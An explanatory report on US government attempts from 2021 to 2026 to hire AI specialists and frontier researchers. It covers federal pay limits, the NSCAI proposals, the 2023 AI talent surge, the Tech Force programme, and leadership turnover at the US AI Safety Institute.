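# Government hiring of frontier AI researchers in the United States and the United Kingdom, 2021 to 2026

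## How governments hire specialists, and what a US commission recommended in 2021

Since 2021 the governments of the United States and the United Kingdom have both tried to hire specialists in artificial intelligence. They want these people to test the most capable AI models, write rules for them, buy AI systems sensibly and, in some proposals, build such systems inside government. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, want the same people and pay them far more. A civil service fills posts by open competition so that politicians cannot give jobs to their friends, and it pays people in the same grade roughly the same. These practices make it slow to hire a particular person and hard to pay that person an unusually high salary.

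A frontier AI researcher is someone able to do research on the most capable AI models, usually with experience at a leading AI company or a top academic group. The US government counts a much wider category, the "AI and AI-enabling role", which also includes data scientists, engineers, product managers and policy staff. A product manager hired for a benefits chatbot and someone who has trained a large language model each add one to the same total. Official hiring figures therefore show little about frontier researchers unless somebody breaks them down.

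### What the US government can pay

Most white-collar federal employees are on the General Schedule, a pay scale of 15 grades with ten steps in each and a supplement for expensive areas. Congress caps this pay at level IV of the Executive Schedule, the separate scale for senior officials. The cap for 2026 is $197,200, according to *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal human resources agency. In Dallas, grade 15 pay starts at $160,836 and rises to $193,005 at step 7, but the cap holds steps 8, 9 and 10 at $197,200, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW*.

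Agencies can offer recruits more than basic pay. Kiran Ahuja, then OPM's director, listed the options for technical staff in a February 2024 memo, *Pay Flexibility, Incentive Pay, and Leave and Workforce Flexibility Programs*. A manager may start a well-qualified recruit at step 10 of the grade. The agency may repay up to $10,000 of student loans a year, to a total of $60,000. It may also pay a recruitment incentive worth 25 percent of basic pay for each year of promised service, for up to four years. A researcher at the $197,200 pay ceiling would get another $49,300 from the full incentive, for a total of $246,500 a year. OPM can raise the incentive limit to 50 percent, but most employees' total pay in a year is capped at level I of the Executive Schedule, $253,100, and the agency must defer anything above that.

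The main exception to the statutory pay ceiling is critical position pay, a higher salary for a post that needs extremely rare expertise. OPM loosened the rules for it in August 2026, as its director, Scott Kupor, announced in *Final Regulations for Critical Position Pay Authority* (2026). Agencies can now request salaries up to $253,100 without showing "exceptional circumstances", and the director can approve more if the agency justifies it with market data. The law allows 800 such posts across the government, but OPM reported in *Critical Position Pay Authority* (2026) that 65 had approval in 2025 and only 25 people received the higher pay. The ceiling therefore explains only part of the problem, because agencies left most of the exceptions unused.

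In May 2026 President Trump approved critical position pay of up to $400,000 for as many as 400 posts, which use up half of the 800 places. The posts are for work on critical minerals and related supply chains, not AI research. FedManager's *Federal Agencies Get Green Light for $400K Pay* (2026) lists engineers and investment, legal and financial professionals among the intended recruits.

AI companies pay their staff in salary and stock, and salary is the smaller part. Business Insider found in visa filings from early 2025 that OpenAI paid 29 technical employees an average base salary of about $292,000, with the highest at $530,000. The filings don't include stock, which averaged about $1.5 million per OpenAI employee, The Wall Street Journal reported at the end of 2025. That average covers the whole staff, so a sought-after researcher probably receives much more.

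Together, the two averages give an OpenAI employee very roughly $1.8 million a year, about nine times the $197,200 that a federal scientist gets at the ceiling. On salary alone, the OpenAI employee gets about one and a half times as much, and critical position pay at $253,100 would close more than half of that difference. Nearly all the rest of the gap in total pay is equity, for which a government has no equivalent.

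Equity also causes problems for people who already own it, because federal criminal law bars employees from working on a government matter that would affect their own financial interests. A researcher who holds OpenAI shares and joins an agency that tests OpenAI's models will usually have to sell the shares or stay away from the work. Selling is difficult while a company is private because the company largely decides when its staff may sell and to whom. An official who must sell can obtain a certificate that defers capital gains tax if the proceeds go into government bonds or diversified funds.

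### How long it takes

In ordinary federal hiring, an agency advertises the post, its personnel staff rate and rank the applicants, and a manager picks from the resulting list. This takes 87 days on average, according to a blog post by OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, quoted in Government Executive's *OPM memo pushes agencies to speed up hiring with AI* (2026). Technical posts seem to take longer. *Reforming Federal Hiring for Tech Policy Talent*, a policy proposal from rebuilding.tech, puts the time to fill them at six to nine months in many cases, compared with weeks at a technology company. The proposal argues for reform, so its figure may be a little high, but federal technology managers have given similar ones.

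Direct hire authority lets an agency appoint a qualified person without the rating and ranking. After President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, OPM granted it across government for certain AI-related jobs, together with temporary appointments under "Schedule A", a set of exceptions to the competitive process, as Government Executive explained in *OPM authorizes hiring flexibilities for AI* (2024). Neither route changes what the agency can pay. The direct hire permission lasts until the end of 2028 unless OPM ends it sooner, under OPM's *Government-wide Hiring Authorities for Advancing Federal Government Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. In December 2025, after the change of president, OPM was still reminding agencies to use direct hire for AI posts, in Hinton's memo *Human Resources Flexibilities for Recruiting and Retaining Information Technology, Cyber, Artificial Intelligence*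 (2025).

Fixed-term appointments, common in technical hiring, appeal to people who would give the government two years but not a career, though they also lead to turnover. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, convened a meeting of federal technology leaders in October 2021 and recorded the discussion in *Digital Services* (2021). One participant described staff finishing their terms and leaving for better-paid industry jobs. Another complaint was that bringing a new person on board took nine months on average, and 19 months in one recent case, for a digital leadership post.

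Candidates for secret work must also pass security vetting. Investigators look into their finances, foreign contacts and past conduct, which commonly takes many months for top-secret access. A candidate can receive and accept a company's offer well before the vetting ends. Security clearances also generally go only to US citizens, and many researchers at American AI companies are not citizens.

### The commission's diagnosis

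Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018 to advise on AI and national security. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was vice chair. The commission delivered its final report in March 2021. The report's chapter on staffing, *Technical Talent in Government* (2021), called the shortage of skilled people in the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies the greatest obstacle to being "AI-ready by 2025".

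The commissioners accepted that the government does not compete with private salaries, that its hiring is cumbersome and that slow clearances hold back every other reform. The biggest obstacle, they wrote, "is not compensation" but the perception, too often correct, that technical people in government struggle to do meaningful work with modern tools. They wanted staff to have up-to-date software, shared data sets and computing infrastructure, along with a career path that let programmers keep programming. They also argued that agencies should not just manage projects and leave all the development to contractors, because an agency without its own experts eventually cannot judge what it is buying.

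For the central claim behind this ranking, the chapter cites discussions between commission staff and two Pentagon technology bodies in May 2019, which is thin support for a statement about the whole labour market. GAO's meeting provides some further support. One participant's agency had filled AI posts through the normal civil service process before it had the projects or technical environment ready, and most of the recruits left because they had too little relevant work. But people at the same meeting also called federal pay uncompetitive and reported losing staff to agencies that paid more. Nearly everyone there already worked in government or close to it. GAO did not ask people who had turned down federal jobs, who would know best whether pay was the deciding factor.

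The ranking is also more plausible for some workers than for others. A data scientist choosing between a federal job and an ordinary corporate one may well care most about tools and interesting projects. It is much less clear that better tools would persuade someone who would have to give up $1.5 million a year in shares.

### The proposals and what became of them

The most ambitious proposal was a United States Digital Service Academy, a degree-granting university modelled on the five military academies but for civilian officials. The commission had worked out many of the details by July 2020, when Federal News Network reported them. Congress would provide $40 million over two years to lay the groundwork, and a first class of 500 would enrol three years after the money arrived. Students would intern at agencies and companies and go through security vetting while they studied, so they would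 not have to wait for clearance when they were hired. After graduating, they would have to work for the government for five years, starting at grade 7 of the General Schedule.

Lawmakers were receptive to the proposed university in 2021, though commissioner Mignon Clyburn warned them that the first class might take up to seven years to graduate, Federal News Network reported. Some of the technology leaders GAO consulted thought master's degrees would suit agencies better than undergraduate ones. The leaders also pointed out that an agency at its headcount limit could not hire the graduates. Congress never founded the university. In the defence act for fiscal year 2023, it instead created a smaller programme, the Defense Department's Cyber and Digital Service Academy, a scholarship scheme that pays for study at existing universities in return for service.

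The National Reserve Digital Corps was meant for people who would not leave their jobs. Like military reservists, members would serve part-time, working for the government at least 38 days a year as advisers, instructors or developers. Under the 2020 version of the proposal, the White House budget office would run the corps, agencies would pay for the reservists' time, and each member could receive up to $50,000 towards student loans or further AI training. Reservists would have to recuse themselves from work that conflicted with their main employment. This could bar an AI company's employees from much of the work, including any testing of their employer's models.

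This proposal reached Congress as a bill several times. Representatives Tony Gonzales, a Republican, and Robin Kelly, a Democrat, were among the sponsors of the first version in July 2021, which died in committee, according to LegiScan's *National Digital Reserve Corps Act* (2021). A January 2023 version would have had members serve 30 days a year for three years, with pay limited to $10,000 a year, according to LegiPlex's *National Digital Reserve Corps Act* (2023). That is about $333 a day, less than half the daily pay of a federal employee at the 2026 General Schedule ceiling. Another bill went to committee that June, according to LegiScan's *National Digital Reserve Corps Act* (2023), and in 2024 Gonzales tried to add the corps to the annual defence bill through his *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 118-36*. None of these attempts created a corps. The proposal's purpose also shifted,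 and Kelly presented the reintroduced bill as a way to build cybersecurity infrastructure, according to a statement from the Office of Rep. Robin Kelly.

For full-time staff, the commission wanted each department to set up a Digital Corps with its own training, promotion rules and standards. The model was the Army's Medical Corps, which lets doctors have careers as doctors inside an organisation built around soldiers. The departmental corps did not become a government-wide system. The commission also asked for new civilian job classifications in software development, software engineering, data science, knowledge management and AI. This was partly achieved when OPM created a classification for data scientists at the end of 2021.

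On August 30, 2021, the General Services Administration, which runs much of the government's shared property and technology, launched the US Digital Corps, which has nearly the same name as the body NSCAI proposed. Its partners were the White House budget and science offices, OPM and the federal cybersecurity agency. The Corps is a two-year fellowship for technologists early in their careers, who can move into permanent posts afterwards. Wikipedia's *United States Digital Corps* credits the idea to the Day One Project, a policy programme at the Federation of American Scientists, so the fellowship does not count as an NSCAI proposal that the government carried out. It later became one of the recruitment channels for the AI talent surge that followed the 2023 executive order.

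Very little in the commission's plan was aimed at frontier AI researchers. The academy would have trained graduates in subjects from cybersecurity to molecular biology, for a grade whose starting pay in Dallas is below $67,100. The departmental corps were for software developers and data scientists. Only the reserve corps could plausibly have attracted a senior researcher from an AI company, but only for a few weeks a year, and the conflict-of-interest rules would have been an obstacle. Schmidt had told reporters in 2020 that he doubted a small, secret group could keep a lead in AI. If the government put people in Los Alamos, the site of the wartime atomic bomb project, and asked them to invent algorithms, he said, others elsewhere would probably invent similar ones at about the same time. On that view, recruiting a few dozen exceptional researchers matters less than making sure thousands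 of ordinary officials understand the technology, and the commission's proposals suit the second goal much better.

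## The 2023 AI talent surge and the Tech Force that followed it

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. The order mostly concerned how companies develop AI and how agencies use it, but one section directed the government to hire people who understood the technology. The White House called the resulting campaign the AI talent surge. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and at the end of that year his administration announced its own recruitment programme, Tech Force, with a target of 1,000 people.

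### How the surge worked

Most of the hiring instructions were due in December 2023, according to GAO's *Agencies Are Implementing Management and Personnel Requirements* (2024). The White House science and budget offices had to decide which work most needed AI staff and what kinds of people to recruit. OPM had to review whether agencies needed more flexible hiring rules, and the government's technology fellowship programmes had to plan a rapid recruitment drive. The deputy White House chief of staff for policy convened an AI and Tech Talent Task Force, which coordinated the work and met weekly from November 2023, then monthly from February 2024.

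GAO examined 13 of the order's requirements on AI management and hiring and found that agencies had fully met all of them. An agency met a requirement if it could document that it had held the meeting, issued the memo or written the plan. The finding is therefore good evidence that agencies put the required processes in place, but it doesn't show who took the jobs.

Applicants could find AI posts across the government on one web page, and by February 2024 four technology programmes had received about 2,300 applications through it. OPM also recruited data scientists through pooled hiring. The Federation of American Scientists' *Successful Pooled Hiring Starts With Diving the Deep End* explains that agencies share one announcement and one assessment, and any participating agency can hire from the resulting list of qualified candidates without running its own competition. Ten specialists from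 nine agencies worked out what skills the data scientists needed, and OPM posted the advertisement in January 2024.

Direct hire authority was the main way to speed up hiring. About 30 percent of announcements for AI and AI-enabling jobs used it in the first months, according to the AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024). The rest presumably used the ordinary competitive process or temporary appointments.

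Three existing programmes also recruited for the surge: the US Digital Corps, the Presidential Innovation Fellows and the US Digital Service. The Fellows programme places senior technologists in agencies for a year. The Digital Service, then a White House unit of more than 200 people, worked on public-facing government services.

### Who applied and who came

The campaign had no trouble attracting applicants. In the two weeks after Biden signed the order, the Presidential Innovation Fellows and the Digital Corps received more than 2,500 applications for AI and AI-enabling roles. The Digital Service drew 3,109 new applicants, 507 of them with relevant expertise, but had made only one AI hire by the end of March 2024. The Task Force gave these figures for each route:

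| Route | Rise in AI applicants | Hires, October 30, 2023 to March 31, 2024 | Planned hires, April to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Digital Service | 2,325% | 1 | 7 |
| Presidential Innovation Fellows | 604% | 21 | 13 |
| US Digital Corps | 176% | 0 | 52 |
| Agencies' own hiring | about 200% | more than 150 | no figure |
| Total | about 288% | at least 172 | at least 72 |

The figure of 150 that officials usually quoted for March 2024 counts only hires that agencies made and reported themselves. More than 15 agencies had brought in at least one person.

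The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) reported that the total had passed 200 by July 26, 2024, counting both national security and other roles. The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) reported that it had passed 250 by the order's first anniversary. OPM (2024) repeated that number on November 12, and it was the last official count before 2025.

*The Biden-Harris Record* (2025), published as the administration left office, gives a much larger number. It credits OPM's new hiring authorities, an AI jobs portal and a hiring event with getting "more than 700 AI professionals" into "public service roles". OPM did not explain how it counted them. State and local governments also recruited at the job fairs, so the 700 may include people who never worked for the federal government. It would be a mistake to read the figure as growth from 250.

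The target is also less clear than press coverage suggested. In July 2024 the administration was nearly halfway to its goal of 500 hires by the end of September 2025, according to Federal News Network's *White House says agencies hired 200 AI experts so far*. But the task force's table lists the 500 as additional hires, to be made after August 2024. On that reading, the goal was nearly 750 hires in total, and the surge had reached only about a third of that by the last published count. The target also left out the Defense Department, which planned to hire more than 9,000 AI and AI-enabling staff by fiscal 2025. A category that broad doesn't measure the hiring of scarce researchers.

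The category is so large partly because the task force also counted economists, sociologists, civil rights lawyers, programme managers and the recruiters who fill all these roles. The closest thing to a breakdown by role covers the 114 technologists whom the Presidential Innovation Fellows and the Digital Corps expected to hire in 2024. Of these, 35 were "AI-specific", 51 were "AI-enabling" and 28 were neither.

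The task force did not publish the roles or previous employers of hires for the surge as a whole, so its figures do not show whether any came from a leading AI company, although a few may well have. Most of the work that officials described had little to do with frontier research. Recruits wrote policy on how agencies should use AI, advised on AI spending and looked for ways to speed up permits.

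The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ran one of the largest single efforts. Its AI Corps set out to recruit 50 specialists by direct hire, for work such as forecasting supply chain disruptions and investigating fentanyl trafficking. The first 15 had started by late July 2024, and more than 30 by the end of October. Michael Boyce, the Corps' director, thought federal job titles put off good candidates. He said in GovCIO's *Federal AI Chiefs Laud Hiring Authorities in Search for AI Talent* that agencies advertise for an "IT specialist", a title that many AI experts do not recognise and that large technology companies do not use.

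### Surge or blip

Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor who studies how government uses technology, praised OPM for granting direct hire authority but doubted that the campaign would last. The AI in Government Act of 2020 had required OPM to forecast how many AI staff the government would need and to create a job classification for them, but OPM was more than a year and a half late. Ho told a reporter, in remarks that Stanford Law School republished, that without the forecast and classification the surge could become a "talent blip". The worry is reasonable, since an agency without a forecast or job category for its AI staff will struggle to budget for them or even count them once a campaign ends.

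The task force responded that it was repairing the hiring system as well as filling posts. Agencies now had a shared library of job descriptions, a working group of recruiters, and job fairs where some managers made tentative offers on the spot. Pat Tamburrino, a former chief human capital officer of the Defense Department, agreed in Government Executive's *Agencies get creative to recruit AI experts*. He called the hiring numbers "interesting" but said the real achievement was that agencies could now recruit more efficiently.

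The task force conceded that the government cannot match private pay for technical roles, and OPM had asked Congress to raise the limits on several kinds of extra pay. The task force also surveyed 161 federal employees at 36 agencies. About half said they lacked the data, software or computing power to build, test or audit AI. NSCAI had made much the same complaint in 2021.

Ho's prediction has held up better than the reasoning behind it. Several of the repairs survived the change of president. Direct hire authority for AI jobs stayed in force, and the Trump administration kept the chief AI officers that Biden's order had placed in each agency, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*. But the recruitment drive depended on a presidential order that the July 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal, so a staffing forecast and a new job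 classification would probably not have saved it.

### What happened to the hires

Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025 and froze federal hiring the same day. The shared list of data scientists still existed in February, but OPM's *Cross Gov Data Scientist Talent Pool Request Form* (2025) stated that a freeze was in effect and required officials to personally verify details of the post before using the list. That month agencies also dismissed thousands of probationary employees, who are usually in their first year or two in a job and have weaker protection against dismissal. Courts ordered agencies to reinstate many of them, at least for a time. Anyone hired through the surge in 2024 was still in the probationary period or had only just finished it.

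The Trump administration closed 18F, a software consultancy inside the General Services Administration, and turned the US Digital Service into the US DOGE Service, the home of Elon Musk's cost-cutting effort. By May 2026 the government had lost more than 16,500 IT workers since Trump took office, according to FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program* (2026). Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026) reports that it lost almost 20,000 technology workers in 2025, probably because the article uses a wider definition.

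Neither total shows how many of the 250 surge hires left, but this hardly affects the overall balance, because the smaller of the two losses is about 66 times the number hired in the surge.

Some of the recruits did stay. In July 2026 the Digital Corps graduated its biggest class so far (Robles, 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*). These fellows almost certainly joined in 2024, during the surge, because the fellowship lasts two years and, as of May 2026, the Corps had taken in no new class since Trump's return. They were early-career recruits, with a starting salary of about $86,000 in Washington.

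### Tech Force

OPM launched Tech Force in December 2025 and planned to hire 1,000 people for two-year terms through the same kind of pooled hiring the surge had used. Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025) pointed out that the government had lost more than 300,000 employees that year.

Bloomberg Government's *Trump Partners With AI Firms to Build Tech Talent Pipeline* (2025) described the intended recruits as 1,000 "artificial intelligence experts". In June, Kupor (2026) told agencies in *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions* that 911 Tech Force candidates were ready to hire. They were on three lists, none of which was for AI research: 431 software engineers, 271 project managers and 209 data analysts. Each candidate had passed a technical assessment, a résumé review and a technical interview.

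Tech Force pays well for early-career staff. OPM first advertised salaries of $130,000 to $195,000, according to The Week's *Trump wants to build out AI with a new ‘Tech Force’*, and by May 2026 the range was $150,000 to $200,000. The top figure is slightly above the General Schedule ceiling of $197,200, so it is probably rounded or includes a bonus. Recruits enter at grade 14, the second highest, five grades above a Digital Corps fellow. Some were recent graduates, and a person familiar with the programme told Nextgov/FCW that candidates lacked the experience usual at that grade and that the effect on their colleagues' morale was an open question. OPM in effect raised junior recruits' pay by giving them senior grades, but a government can't do the same for a senior researcher because there is almost no room above grade 14.

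Scott Kupor, OPM's director, had hoped to fill the first class as early as the end of March 2026. Agencies received only the first lists of candidates that month, according to Federal News Network (2026). By mid-April three lists held 717 names, according to FedScoop's *OPM is floating hundreds of Tech Force candidates to agencies*. Kevin Hennecken, the programme's director, said at an event at the end of May that it had hired 180 to 200 people but only 10 had started work. Nextgov/FCW and FedScoop both reported his figures, which later summaries repeat. Hennecken expected more than 100 people to have started by the end of June, but the actual number that month was about 60.

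Hiring then sped up, and on November 17, 2026 Kupor said that "just about 500 engineers" were working at agencies, half the original goal (FedScoop, *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers*, 2026). That is twice the surge's last count over a similar length of time, although the surge counted a different mix of jobs. It is also about one recruit for every 33 IT staff who had left by May.

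Several of the delays came from inside the agencies. Kupor said personnel offices were not used to hiring from a central list and were confused about whether laid-off federal employees had priority for the jobs. Those employees had no priority for this type of appointment. Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer, blamed lengthy onboarding. Pete Waterman, who runs the government's security reviews of cloud services, wrote in an August post that the legal preference for military veterans had made hiring difficult for the programme. He was temporarily put on leave over the post.

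Like the Tech Force, the older Presidential Management Fellows scheme chose its finalists centrally and left agencies to decide whether to hire them. LawAI's *US Tech Force* reports that, in the ten years before the scheme closed in 2025, on average half the finalists never got a federal job. A central list saves agencies the work of screening, but each agency still needs a vacancy, the money to fill it and a manager who wants the candidate.

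OPM has nonetheless extended the model. In June 2026 the Pentagon started a "War Force" under Tech Force (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon launches 'War Force' initiative to onboard tech talent*). It is looking for hundreds of engineers with skills in AI, machine learning, automation and data systems (Jamison, 2026, *OPM, DOW Launch War Force Recruiting Initiative*). These posts are closer to AI jobs than those on the first three lists, though they are still in engineering. OPM does not particularly expect Tech Force recruits to stay after two years, but a House bill introduced in November would give them a faster route to permanent jobs (Newhouse, 2026, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*).

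### Managers who keep their stock

Tech Force's partnerships with companies are the part of the programme that matters most for frontier AI researchers, although they are a small part and OPM did not design them for these researchers. The programme began with 28 partner companies, including OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and xAI, and had about 40 by May 2026. The companies help train recruits and can lend the government experienced managers, who take unpaid leave.

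These managers may keep stock that they have earned but do not yet fully own because it has not vested. The Justice Department approved the arrangement in March 2026, which made some ethics experts uneasy. Leading AI companies pay mostly in stock, so the arrangement removes much of the financial cost of working in government for a while, at least for the shares already earned. At the end of May, FedScoop reported that the first manager was about to start, at OPM itself, and that just over 15 more were waiting for a suitable agency. Hennecken would not name the first manager's company.

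The same arrangement probably would not work for someone who tests AI models, because the conflict-of-interest law would still apply. A researcher who kept OpenAI stock might be barred even from testing a competitor's model, since a bad result for Anthropic or Google could raise the stock's value.

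## Staffing the US institute that tests frontier models

The surge and Tech Force mostly recruited for agencies that use AI. The US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up in November 2023, needed frontier AI researchers from the start because its main task was to test the most capable models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a chemical or biological weapon. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By the end of September 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

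### A $10 million budget

The institute belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency whose scientists develop measurement methods and technical standards. NIST was therefore a reasonable place for people working out how to measure what an AI model can do, but it was less able to pay for them. In March 2024 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, announced up to $10 million to establish the institute, according to VentureBeat. The next month Axios reported that NIST was short of cash and had asked Congress for $65 million to carry out key parts of Biden's executive order.

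The institute still gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That would pay five or six OpenAI employees at the average salary and stock given earlier.

People with quite different politics have called for the institute to get more resources. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing in January 2026 that it "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). OpenAI has also asked policymakers to increase its funding. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, complains in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* that the institute lacks proper funding and a law authorising it. Since few people openly oppose more funding, the budget has probably stayed small because neither Congress nor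 the Commerce Department made it a priority.

NIST has more freedom over pay than most agencies, except at the top of the scale. Since the late 1980s it has used broad pay bands instead of General Schedule grades, and managers can offer recruits a salary well up the band regardless of their years of service. The highest band for scientists corresponds roughly to grade 15 and has the same ceiling. The bands therefore help NIST recruit recent PhD graduates, whom the General Schedule might place too low, but barely help it recruit senior researchers.

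NIST does not seem to publish a yearly count of the institute's staff, but the budget roughly indicates how many people it can employ. $10 million would pay about 50 people at the ceiling salary of $197,200. If benefits add a third to the cost per person, the number falls below 40, with nothing left for computing or travel. The workforce could be somewhat larger if many staff earn less or other organisations pay some of them.

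The institute uses people who are paid by other organizations. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invites AI experts to get involved through guest researcher arrangements and nonprofits as well as federal jobs. Under a long-standing federal exchange law, a university can also lend an academic to the government and keep paying their salary. The law covers universities and nonprofits but not companies, so the institute cannot use it to bring in an OpenAI or Anthropic employee who wants to keep company pay.

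### The first leadership team

Commerce named the institute's director and chief technology officer in February 2024 and five more leaders on April 16, as NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* records. The seven came from these places:

| Name | Post at the institute | Came from |
|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director | White House |
| Elham Tabassi | Chief technology officer | NIST |
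| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety | Alignment Research Center; OpenAI before that |
| Adam Russell | Chief vision officer | University of Southern California |
| Mara Quintero Campbell | Acting chief operating officer and chief of staff | Another Commerce Department agency |
| Rob Reich | Senior adviser | Stanford University, on leave |
| Mark Latonero | Head of international engagement | White House science office |

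Christiano was the only one who had worked at a leading AI company. He had run OpenAI's language model alignment team, which worked to make models do what people intend, and was one of the main developers of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it towards the preferred ones. He later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, and started the testing project that became METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. The Commerce Department said his job at the institute was to design and run tests of frontier models, especially for abilities that matter to national security.

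Few people, if any, were better qualified for that job than Christiano, and the government hired him at federal pay. But he had left OpenAI in 2021, three years earlier, so he was not choosing between a government salary and a current OpenAI stock grant. He did have to give up his seat on the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board. His appointment is good evidence that a government can recruit an eminent researcher from a nonprofit, but weaker evidence that it can recruit someone who would have to forfeit millions of dollars in unvested shares.

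### Objections inside NIST

In March 2024, before Christiano's appointment was official, at least two anonymous sources told VentureBeat that NIST employees and scientists had threatened to resign over it. Some objected to his ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and to longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future. They feared that these views would compromise the institute's objectivity. Critics of the movement argued that its concern with human extinction drew attention away from present harms such as bias and misinformation.

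The other complaint was about how Christiano was hired. One source said he had been rushed through the process without staff knowing, and the appointment reportedly came directly from Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, although the post was not political. In December 2023 members of both parties on the House science committee had already criticised how NIST made decisions about the institute, because it had not announced a competitive process for planned research grants.

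Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists partly agreed with both sides. He called Christiano "extremely qualified" to work on chemical, biological and nuclear risks, which Biden's order had specifically assigned to NIST, and argued that people should celebrate a quick hire because the order's deadlines required one. He also understood why scientists used to well-grounded measurement were uneasy about testing for hypothetical risks. He thought Raimondo should reconsider the appointment if it made NIST's best scientists quit.

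In the April announcement, Raimondo said that the government needed "the top talent our nation has to offer" and that all the new leaders were the best in their fields, but she did not publicly answer the objections one by one. Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, endorsed Christiano in Axios's story that day. Cuéllar said the choice showed that Commerce was serious about handling AI risks in a "neutral, and balanced way", which at least addressed the worry about objectivity.

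No wave of resignations is publicly known to have followed, and it never became clear how many people had threatened to resign. The episode shows a difficulty with letting agencies pick an outstanding person and appoint them within weeks, as government reformers want. Colleagues who were hired through open competition can see this as the favouritism that competition exists to prevent, particularly when they distrust the person's views.

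### Departures and a new name in 2025

Kelly left in February 2025, about a year after taking the job and less than a month after Trump's inauguration. *US AI Safety Institute Director Leaves* (2025) reported her departure as officials and technology executives headed to Paris for an international AI summit. She soon joined Anthropic. Tabassi later moved to the Brookings Institution, a think tank.

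The institute was then threatened by the dismissals of probationary employees. It was little more than a year old, so nearly everyone it had hired from outside government was on probation. Press reports in February 2025 said that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 people, which could have left the institute with almost no staff. In the first round, in early March, NIST dismissed roughly 70 people. It is not clear how many of them worked at the institute, but its core testing work continued. The threat alone probably deterred some recruits, since outside researchers could see that the newest staff would be the first to go.

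In June Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, took "safety" out of the institute's name. He said officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation for too long (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). By March 2026 NIST listed the institute's focus areas as spreading the use of AI in the US economy, promoting American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, and keeping American AI secure from adversaries (NIST, 2026).

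Christiano stayed for more than a year after the renaming, though a researcher who had joined to reduce the risks of advanced AI might have seen it as a reason to leave. The institute still tested frontier models for dangerous abilities, and some of the same technical work can be described as either "security" or "safety".

### Collin Burns, April 2026

In April 2026 Commerce chose Collin Burns, a frontier AI researcher, as the institute's director. Burns had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and was known for research on whether one can detect what a language model internally represents as true. Kelly, unlike Burns, had been a White House policy aide. The appointment would have put someone who had recently worked at two leading AI companies in charge of testing their models.

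The Washington Post reported that the administration pushed Burns out after four days in the job because of his connection with Anthropic, and Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* repeats that account. The Commerce Department said that Burns was still going through onboarding when it selected someone else, according to Mitchell's April 23 article in the Daily Signal. An official thanked him for his willingness to serve and said that the department had decided to move in a different direction. The Daily Signal amended the article, which had originally stated that Burns would leave the institute.

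If Burns's four days ended on that Thursday, he started on about Monday, April 20. The two versions could fit the same dates, because a new federal employee can take the oath on the first morning and spend the next weeks on paperwork, computer accounts and ethics forms. Burns could have been both in the job and in onboarding. The Associated Press later wrote that the government had hired the director and then fired him within days.

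Accounts differ more on the reason, because Commerce gave none. The Anthropic explanation is plausible because that spring the company had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had declared it a "supply chain risk". Commerce must have known where Burns had worked when it chose him, and nothing about his career changed that week. The objection therefore probably came from outside the department, or from someone senior in it who learned of the choice late.

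A later report fits this reading. At about the same time, in April, Lutnick invited Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to help manage the institute, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. The White House was evidently taking a closer interest in who ran the institute, though the report does not connect this with Burns. The administration was also not avoiding Anthropic altogether, since the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos Preview, a powerful Anthropic model available to only about 40 organisations, according to Mitchell's article.

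Burns left a job at Anthropic to take the post. Neither Mitchell nor Straight Arrow estimates how much he lost by leaving, and public accounts do not establish whether he had sold any shares. Someone leaving an AI company normally forfeits unvested stock. Burns would also have had to sell any shares he already owned, because the institute's director could hardly stay out of every matter involving Anthropic. An employee who sells shares in a private company usually cannot buy them back after losing the government job.

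Burns had accepted federal pay and the government had managed to appoint him, so on any reading of the dispute the obstacle was politics rather than pay or hiring procedure. The case is also likely to discourage other researchers, especially at Anthropic, from taking government posts, since they could lose the job within a week because of where they had worked before.

### Chris Fall and the search for a successor

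Commerce's replacement, Chris Fall, was an experienced science administrator. He had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, held senior posts at the Office of Naval Research and spent three years as a vice president at MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the government (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). He had not worked at an AI company, which spared him the suspicion Burns had faced but meant that the institute again had a director from outside frontier research.

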